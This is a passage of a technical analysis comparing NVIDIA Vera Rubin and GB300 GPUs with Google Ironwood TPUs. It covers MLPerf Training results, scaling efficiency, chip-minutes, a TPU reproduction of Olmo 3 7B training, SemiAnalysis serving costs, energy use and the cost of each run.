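NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 2x" is accurate, but the median gain is 1.5x. DeepSeek-V3 gained more than the other benchmarks, perhaps because it depends so heavily on communication between GPUs. Vera Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions, which is twice the Grace Blackwell rate. The DeepSeek-V3 systems also filled at least 15 racks each, while the others fitted into one or two, so this is the only comparison in which the network between racks matters much. Rojas attributes the new rack's lead to better coordination and faster memory, not "more silicon".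 Faster links probably explain part of the extra gain on DeepSeek-V3, but the GPU is also new, and these results can't separate the two effects.

Koparkar reports that increasing the number of Vera Rubin GPUs from 256 to 1,024 cut the training time from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of about 97%.

Scaling is relatively easy over this range. At the minimum batch size, each of 1,024 GPUs still has 15 sequences to process, compared with fewer than two per chip in Google's largest run. The smaller Vera Rubin system also spanned at least four racks, so the 97% figure excludes the slowdown from moving from one rack to several, when some traffic first has to use the slower network.

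On the reinforcement learning benchmark, Qwen3.5 397B GRPO, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 10.44 minutes. NVIDIA didn't use this size for its comparison with GB300, so the gain of 1.4 applies only to systems of 64 GPUs.

NVIDIA has since rerun Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and DLRMv4 on Vera Rubin with newer software, and reports shorter times. MLCommons has not verified these reruns, so they don't count as MLPerf results.

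### The runs on 10,240 GPUs

NVIDIA's fastest DeepSeek-V3 run used 10,240 GB300 GPUs. Its exact time is not established, but it must be below Google's 1.70 minutes. Google's time was also for DeepSeek-V3, as Rißka confirms in *MLPerf Training Benchmarks*, an article on the German technology site ComputerBase.

NVIDIA's own run on 1,024 GPUs took 8.03 minutes. Ten times as many GPUs could at best cut that to 0.80 minutes, so the time on that many GPUs lies between 0.80 and 1.70 minutes.

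CoreWeave's June results allow a rough guess within that range. A formula fitted to them gives 1.79 minutes for 10,240 GB300 GPUs, so NVIDIA must have improved on June's performance to beat Google. The formula gives 10.2 minutes for 1,024 GPUs, and NVIDIA's November system was 27% faster. If the largest system improved by the same factor, it took about 1.4 minutes. But the formula is based on three measurements from a different company's cluster, so the true figure could easily be 1.2 or 1.6.

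If each time has a 5% margin of error, NVIDIA would have needed to finish in about 1.54 minutes or less for its lead over Google to be clearly larger than the noise. A time of 1.65 minutes would still have won, but the two systems would have been practically equal.

Microsoft Azure also used 10,240 GPUs in November, but of the older GB200 type. That was 25% more than the 8,192 it had entered in June, which were spread over 128 racks and trained Llama 3.1 405B in just over seven minutes. Microsoft's azinheidarshenas (2026), in *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*, called the June system the largest GB200 cluster reported in MLPerf Training at the time.

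Azure's November time is not established either. Koparkar mentions the run while discussing DeepSeek-V3, so it was presumably on that benchmark. If so, Azure probably finished behind Google. In June, 8,192 GB200 GPUs took 3.34 minutes on DeepSeek-V3. With 25% more GPUs and perfect scaling, that time would fall to 2.67 minutes, and Azure would still have had to run 57% faster to match Google's 1.70 minutes.

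### Google's scaling series

Google also ran DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 and 4,096 Ironwood chips. Rißka gives the times as 5.03 and 2.62 minutes. With the GRPO result, these runs bring the number of identified Google results to four out of ten.

Google's scaling efficiency was 96% in the first doubling and 77% in the second. Rißka mistakenly reports these figures as the increases in performance. Going from 5.03 to 2.62 minutes makes training 92% faster, which is 96% of the ideal doubling in speed, and going from 2.62 to 1.70 minutes makes it 54% faster. Over the whole range, Google's efficiency was 74%, compared with 69% for CoreWeave's GB300 series in June.

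Google was 10% faster than CoreWeave at 2,048 chips, 18% faster at 4,096 and 19% faster at 8,192. The lead barely changed in the last doubling because both companies had an efficiency of 77%. About half of Google's final lead was present at the smallest size, and most of the rest came from better scaling between 2,048 and 4,096 chips. This split is approximate because every time has 5% noise. The nearly constant lead after 4,096 chips still counts against the idea that Ironwood's single large network gives it a special advantage at 8,192.

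### Time and chip-minutes

| Benchmark and system | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3 671B** | | | |
| Google, Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 |
| Google, Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 |
| Google, Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |
| NVIDIA, GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| NVIDIA, GB300 | 10,240 | under 1.70 | under 17,408 |
| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin | 256 | about 16 | about 4,100 |
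| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |
| **Qwen3.5 397B GRPO** | | | |
| Google, Ironwood | 640 | 18.02 | 11,533 |
| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 10.44 | 10,691 |

Google's 1.70-minute run used 69% more chip-minutes than NVIDIA's GB300 run on 1,024 GPUs, and 3.3 times as many as the Vera Rubin run. Google's system was eight times as large as the GB300 system, and larger systems waste more of their chips' time. In Google's own series, the same chip used 35% more chip-minutes in the largest system than in the smallest. The 69% difference therefore doesn't mean that a GB300 GPU is 69% faster than an Ironwood chip.

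The fairest comparison available is between 2,048 Ironwood chips, which took 5.03 minutes, and 1,024 GB300 GPUs, which took 8.03 minutes. If 1,024 Ironwood chips had matched NVIDIA's time, doubling them to 2,048 would have had a scaling efficiency of only 80%. Google's next doubling, to 4,096 chips, had an efficiency of 96%. Efficiency normally falls with each doubling, so it is very unlikely that 1,024 Ironwood chips would have been as fast as 1,024 GB300 GPUs.

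If the first doubling had also been 96% efficient, 1,024 Ironwood chips would have needed about 9.7 minutes. A GB300 GPU would then be about 20% faster than an Ironwood chip on this benchmark, and a Vera Rubin GPU about 2.3 times as fast. The 20% gap is modest but larger than the noise. Ironwood was ahead in the comparison of Google's November times with CoreWeave's from June. Five months of work on software and networks may well account for the reversal.

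The gap is much smaller on the GRPO benchmark. NVIDIA finished in 58% of Google's time but used 60% more chips, so its run took only 7% fewer chip-minutes. With perfect scaling, 640 Vera Rubin GPUs would have taken 16.7 minutes, compared with Google's 18.02. Real systems lose efficiency as they grow, so 640 GPUs would probably have finished somewhat sooner than that. Vera Rubin is therefore probably the faster chip here too, but by much less than a factor of 2.3.

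There are several possible reasons why Ironwood comes closer on this benchmark:

- Part of the work in reinforcement learning, such as waiting for the longest rollouts or testing the generated code, may gain little from a faster accelerator.
- The benchmark was new in this round, and NVIDIA may have had less time to tune its programs for it than for DeepSeek-V3.
- NVIDIA's system may have been too large to use its GPUs well. If each step has a fixed number of rollouts, more GPUs means fewer rollouts for each, and the GPUs have to read the model's weights from memory for less useful output.

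Scale alone probably doesn't explain it, because Vera Rubin's advantage over GB300 on this benchmark was also unusually small at 64 GPUs. If Vera Rubin were also 1.4 times as fast at 1,024 GPUs, a GB300 system of that size would have used about 15,000 chip-minutes, compared with Ironwood's 11,533. This is weak evidence that Ironwood is at least as fast as GB300 at reinforcement learning. But the GB300 estimate is for a larger system, and a scaling efficiency of 77% from 640 to 1,024 GPUs would account for the whole difference. NVIDIA's GB300 time on 64 GPUs would settle the question only if Google ran a system of similar size.

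Chip-minutes also count every accelerator equally, although a Vera Rubin GPU and an Ironwood chip differ in price and power consumption. A customer who could rent two Ironwood chips for less than one Vera Rubin GPU might reasonably choose the slower chip.

### Who won

Koparkar writes that NVIDIA "swept every MLPerf Training v6.1 benchmark". This is true by time to train, since NVIDIA hardware was fastest on all seven. Rojas goes further and writes that, on most of the benchmarks, the new rack beat every system ever tested. NVIDIA's claim covers only this round, and two of the seven benchmarks had no earlier results.

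The German site Hardwareluxx saw the round as a success for Google as well. In the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Schilling writes that NVIDIA scales to 10,240 GPUs and Google keeps pace ("hält Schritt"). That doesn't contradict NVIDIA's claim, since Google could be slower on every benchmark and still come close on some. On DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA needed, or at least chose to use, a system of more than 8,192 GPUs to beat Google's time of 1.70 minutes.

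"Keeps pace" is harder to defend as a description of the whole round. On GRPO, NVIDIA was 73% faster in wall-clock time, though the two companies were close in chip-minutes. On DeepSeek-V3, their wall-clock times were probably close, but Vera Rubin was far ahead per chip. No Ironwood times are established for the other five benchmarks, so nothing supports the claim there.

Either ranking could change with the number of chips. Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's best chip on DeepSeek-V3 by a wide margin, but it didn't win that benchmark because NVIDIA entered ten times as many of the older GPUs. To match Google's 1.70 minutes, a Vera Rubin system would have needed to be 2.4 times as fast as the 1,024-GPU one, which would take about 3,100 GPUs at 80% efficiency. NVIDIA says it used two platforms to show the strengths of both, but it may not have had a large enough Vera Rubin cluster ready in time.

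Google could also have changed the GRPO result by using more chips. To match NVIDIA's 10.44 minutes, it would have needed about 1,105 Ironwood chips with perfect scaling, or about 1,380 at 80% efficiency. Both are less than a sixth of a pod. Perhaps Google found that the benchmark scales badly beyond 640 chips, or didn't consider a faster time worth the effort.

The outcome also depends on which companies enter and which hardware they use. AMD, the other large maker of GPUs for AI, entered its MI350 series but not the newer MI455X, which it had already introduced. Rißka notes that AMD compared its results with NVIDIA's B200 or B300, depending on which made AMD look better. Google entered Ironwood but not its successor for training, TPU 8t, which is a closer match for Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's newest rack therefore competed against other companies' previous-generation hardware.

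A win may not mean much when there is little competition, as in the June round. Wccftech compared NVIDIA's best time on Llama 3.1 8B, 4.46 minutes, with 58.63 minutes for the nearest alternative. NVIDIA used 1,024 GPUs for that run. If the alternative was a single server with eight accelerators, a common size, it used only about a tenth as many chip-minutes as NVIDIA's system.

Every entrant on DeepSeek-V3 in June, including Google, used NVIDIA GPUs, so NVIDIA, which finished in 2.02 minutes, faced no competition from other chips. Ironwood's time in November was shorter than that.

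## Tests of TPUs outside MLPerf

MLPerf's time to train leaves out much of what a company would want to know before choosing a chip. It doesn't include the hardware's hourly cost, the work of adapting software to the chip or, in most entries, electricity use. A run of under two minutes also can't show whether a system works reliably for weeks. Two tests from autumn 2026 cover some of this. In one, Google trained a language model on TPUs and compared it with the original, which had been trained on GPUs. In the other, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured the cost of running models for users on Ironwood.

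### Reproducing Olmo 3 7B

Olmo 3 7B is a dense language model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes its data, code, weights and checkpoints, so others can repeat the training and compare results as it progresses. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this on Google Cloud TPUs. Its named authors are Google engineers, and Ai2's team is a co-author.

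The first stage, general pretraining, ran on Ironwood and covered about 5.93 trillion tokens in 1.41 million steps, whereas Google's 1.70-minute MLPerf run probably took fewer than 70 steps. The second stage, mid-training, ran on the older TPU v5p. The team had written recipes for a third stage on long texts and for post-training, but had not run them by September.

The engineers started from Ai2's initial weights, converted for MaxText. Given the same text, the converted model and the original ranked the same next token as most likely 98.75% of the time, and rounding probably caused the mismatches. During training, the loss followed Ai2's published curve and ended at the same level.

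A matching loss curve can mislead, as the team found when MaxText appeared to be beating Ai2's original. Tests on held-out text, which the model had not trained on, exposed a bug in the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, and showed that the apparent improvement was memorisation. The reproduced model matched the original on held-out tests after both stages. This is much better evidence than an MLPerf time that TPUs can train a model as well as GPUs can, because MLPerf also uses held-out text but stops at a loss far above a finished model's.

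The shared starting weights could have made a match easier, so the team also trained from its own random weights for about 50,000 steps, or 3.5% of the run. The loss again stayed close to Ai2's. The reproduction wasn't exact. For example, it used a single learning-rate schedule where Ai2 had joined two, but this doesn't seem to have affected the result.

### Failures during the run

The run lasted several weeks, and a host computer failed during the second stage. The program went back to its last checkpoint and repeated 127 steps, and the recorded losses matched those from the first time to three decimal places. Exact repetition makes faults easier to find, because engineers can rule out chance when two runs differ.

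At about step 1.05 million, the team lost three-quarters of its computing capacity. It kept the batch size the same on the smaller system by giving each chip more sequences. Speed per chip changed by less than 1%, so scaling efficiency over this fourfold difference in size was close to 100%. Google's MLPerf runs on DeepSeek-V3 had an efficiency of 74% over the same factor.

Olmo is a much easier model to scale. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs about 112 gigabytes during training, less than the memory of one Ironwood chip, and because it has no experts, chips don't have to route tokens to experts on other chips. The Olmo result is therefore weak evidence of how well Ironwood would handle training a model like DeepSeek-V3 for weeks. It is also unclear how much time the run lost to failures, so its goodput can't be compared with that of Google's Gemini runs.

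An outside lab reported a similar experience on older TPUs. In Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the developers of an open 32-billion-parameter model call the v4 and v5p chips they used "completely reliable". Google sometimes reclaimed the machines for other work, but the developers found these interruptions predictable and easy to recover from. Google chose this account for its own blog, so it isn't a neutral sample of customers' experiences.

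### Model FLOPs utilisation

The Olmo team reports speed as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a system's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model requires:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip).

A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 42 billion operations per training token. An Ironwood chip, with a BF16 peak of 2,307 teraflops, could therefore process at most about 54,900 tokens per second. If it processes 24,400, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is about 44%.

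That figure is for the first stage, on Ironwood. The 57.4% that Google advertises is for the second stage, on v5p. A higher MFU doesn't mean a faster chip. If both percentages refer to BF16 peaks, Ironwood performed about 1,027 useful teraflops and v5p about 263, so Ironwood was 3.9 times as fast. Its peak is five times as high, so most of the increase in peak performance carried over to training. A far smaller share of Trillium's increase carried over on MLPerf's GPT-3 benchmark.

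MFU counts only the operations the model needs, even if the chip performs others. Jajoo and colleagues estimate that recomputing intermediate results to save memory adds 25% to 30% to the arithmetic. A chip that ran constantly at its peak rate but did 27% extra arithmetic would have an MFU of 79%.

The number of chips in the Olmo system is unclear, but the Ironwood figure also allows a rough estimate. The first stage needed about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, or some 67,000 chip-hours at 44.5% MFU. That would take 11 days on 256 chips or 22 days on 128, so a run of several weeks suggests a few hundred chips at most.

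If Google's 1.70-minute MLPerf run used BF16, it reached an estimated 39% to 50% of the chips' peak. A huge mixture-of-experts model on 8,192 chips would then have run about as efficiently as the small dense Olmo model did on far fewer. Such efficiency would be surprisingly high, so the Olmo result makes it somewhat more likely that the MLPerf run used FP8.

### The work of moving to a TPU

To switch the Olmo run from Ironwood to v5p, the engineers only had to change the device type in the launch settings. Getting good speed on Ironwood took much more work. They moved communication to the SparseCores, adjusted which results to recompute, and changed how they divided the model among the chips. They say this saved roughly a third of the computing budget.

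Jajoo and colleagues report gains of similar size from tests on 64 Ironwood chips. On a dense model with fewer than 20 billion parameters, moving communication to the SparseCores shortened each step by 22%, and tuning the attention routine shortened it by 12%. If the two savings compound, each step takes 31% less time. On a 110-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the corresponding changes saved 15% and 10%. A customer who moves a program to Ironwood without this tuning could easily lose more speed than the difference between the chips in an MLPerf comparison.

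Tuning can't fully fix a model whose shape doesn't suit the chip. Attention divides its work among several heads, and in Olmo each head uses vectors of 128 numbers. Ironwood's matrix units are 256 wide in BF16, so half their width is idle during attention. The Olmo team tried 16 heads of 256 instead of 32 heads of 128, which leaves the number of parameters and operations unchanged. Training ran 12.4% faster, and the loss matched the original's throughout the 120-billion-token trial. A company designing a new model could easily choose wider heads, but one with a finished model can't change its heads without retraining it.

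### SemiAnalysis's serving tests

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a benchmark of how fast and how cheaply systems serve AI models. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported the benchmark's first Ironwood results in September. The tests ran Qwen3.5 397B, the model in MLPerf's reinforcement learning benchmark, in FP8, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. Ironwood and NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs all used aggregated serving, in which the same chips process the input and generate the output.

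A chip that serves more users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user's answer appears more slowly. The comparison therefore depends on how fast the answers have to be:

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 20 per second per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
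| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

The GPU prices come from SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*. The Ironwood price follows from those prices and the reported leads, and the costs in the third row follow from the first two rows.

SemiAnalysis's headline figure of up to 50% better performance per dollar compares Ironwood with B200 at 20 tokens per second per user. At that speed, Ironwood was only 5% faster per chip, but B200 costs 43% more per hour (1.05 × 1.43 ≈ 1.50), so nearly all of the lead comes from price. Ironwood's lead over B300 was 96%, again mainly because of price. At 100 tokens per second per user, the costs imply that Ironwood was about 14% slower per chip than B200, though still cheaper per token.

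In Ironwood's most favourable result, the first token took an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 on B200 and 2.4 on B300. B200 was cheaper at median response times of around 30 seconds.

### The assumed prices

The $1.21 is an estimate of the total cost of ownership (TCO) for a large AI company that buys Ironwood chips. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, which would raise the lead over B200 to 77%. A company that rents also has to cover Google's profit. According to the cloud vendor Spheron, SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic pays about $1.60. At that price, the lead over a B200 at $1.73 would fall to 14%, but a fair comparison would also need a rental price for the B200.

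Large customers also negotiate GPU prices. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its NVIDIA hardware by having TPUs as an alternative, before it had deployed any TPUs. The TPUs' lead depends heavily on price, so it could shrink if NVIDIA offered discounts. SemiAnalysis's prices are harder to check than its speed measurements because its full cost model is a paid product.

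### GB300 racks and long agent sessions

Ironwood did less well in September against GB300 racks that used disaggregated serving, in which some chips process the input and others generate the answer. Software to do this on TPUs was not yet ready for outside customers. Ibarra and colleagues found the two systems competitive at short and long response times, but GB300 delivered about 30% more per dollar at intermediate ones. That comparison used Google's internal cost for Ironwood. At $1.21 per chip-hour, GB300's lead would be about 53%.

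In November, Shan and colleagues published results for long agent sessions, which can run to dozens of turns. Much of the input in such a session repeats earlier text, so storing and reusing earlier computation saves a lot of work. Disaggregated serving now worked on Ironwood, and on Qwen3.5 in FP8 Ironwood delivered more performance per dollar than GB300 at every speed tested. Better software presumably helped, but the workload also differed from September's, so the change can't be attributed to software alone.

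NVIDIA GPUs can also serve models in 4-bit formats, which lose some accuracy and which Ironwood doesn't support natively. Shan and colleagues report that Ironwood in FP8 was level with GB300 in 4-bit on Qwen3.5. In the same article, they also describe NVIDIA's first 4-bit counter-entry as 1.64 times worse per dollar over most of the range, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement unless the two refer to different versions of the tests. On another model, GLM-5.2, NVIDIA's 4-bit results were better than Ironwood's. These results suggest that Ironwood is very competitive at equal precision, but that customers who accept the lower accuracy of 4-bit formats may do better with NVIDIA on some models.

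SemiAnalysis is independent of both chip makers, but its test results depend partly on how much each system has been tuned. Ibarra and colleagues thank 15 Google employees and describe hundreds of hours of engineering for the first model. They expect models whose dimensions fit the hardware poorly to need far more. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have attention heads of only 64 numbers, which would limit Ironwood's matrix units to a quarter of their peak during attention. One of these models, gpt-oss 20B, is an MLPerf Training benchmark, and Ironwood would probably do worse on it than on DeepSeek-V3.

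### Why serving results don't carry over to training

Serving requires only the forward pass, while training also requires the backward pass, the exchange of gradients and several times as much memory per parameter. The September test also split the model over only a handful of chips, so it didn't measure how well thousands of them work together. A chip with fast memory and a low price can be excellent for serving and still train more slowly than another chip when training speed depends on matrix arithmetic and the network.

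The results are more relevant to reinforcement learning, where part of the system generates rollouts much as a server generates answers. Engineers can run many rollouts at once because no user is waiting for them. Under those conditions, Ironwood was slightly faster per chip than both GPUs in September. This is consistent with Google's GRPO run, which came close to NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin in chip-minutes.

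But about eight in nine of the tokens counted in the September workload were input, whereas a rollout may consist of a short task and thousands of tokens of reasoning. Google's engineers also tuned Ironwood for requests with 1,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, which are closer to rollouts, but Ibarra and colleagues don't compare it with NVIDIA's chips on these. Serving also uses fixed weights, while a reinforcement learning system has to keep sending updated weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

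### Energy

It is unclear whether any entrant reported power use in Training v6.1. Koparkar claims a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt for Vera Rubin, but that figure comes from MLPerf Endpoints, which measures serving rather than training.

*MLPerf Power* (2024) describes MLCommons' method for measuring energy, which 20 organisations developed for systems that draw anything from microwatts to megawatts. Few companies use it for training. IEEE Spectrum reported that Lenovo was the only entrant to include power in the June 2025 round, and that it used 6.11 gigajoules (1,698 kilowatt-hours) to fine-tune a language model on two Blackwell GPUs. That figure can't be right, because even if the whole machine drew a generous 3 kilowatts, the run would have lasted more than three weeks, and two such GPUs should need no more than a few hours for MLPerf's fine-tuning benchmark. The true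 figure was probably 6.11 megajoules, or 1.7 kilowatt-hours.

ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) gives a power draw of 10 megawatts for a full pod of 9,216 chips, which allows a rough estimate of the energy Google's runs used. At that rate, the 8,192 chips in the 1.70-minute run would have drawn 8.9 megawatts and used about 250 kilowatt-hours. The 2,048-chip run, which took 5.03 minutes to reach the same loss, would have used about 186 kilowatt-hours. Both energy figures are probably a little high because they assume full power throughout.

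### The cost of the 1.70-minute run

Google doesn't appear to publish an hourly price for Ironwood. Google Cloud's *SKU Groups* lists on-demand Ironwood products for London, Phoenix, Columbus and the Americas, but no prices, and Spheron found no public rate in July 2026. The best available substitute is the estimate of $1.60 for Anthropic:

8,192 chips × (1.70 / 60) hours × $1.60 ≈ $371.

At Google's estimated internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour, the run cost about $239. Neither figure includes setting up the machines, the repeat runs that MLPerf requires or the engineers' time. At the same pace and $1.60 per chip-hour, the full pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $1.3 million to $1.6 million.

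Prices can also reverse a ranking based on chip-minutes. Google's DeepSeek-V3 run on 2,048 Ironwood chips used 25% more chip-minutes than NVIDIA's on 1,024 GB300 GPUs. At SemiAnalysis's hourly ownership costs of $1.21 per Ironwood chip and $2.31 per GB300 GPU, the Ironwood run cost about $208 and the GB300 run about $317. With the GB300 price unchanged, the Ironwood run would remain cheaper up to $1.84 per chip-hour. NVIDIA's run on 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs would cost less than the Ironwood run's $208 at any price below $2.94 per GPU-hour.
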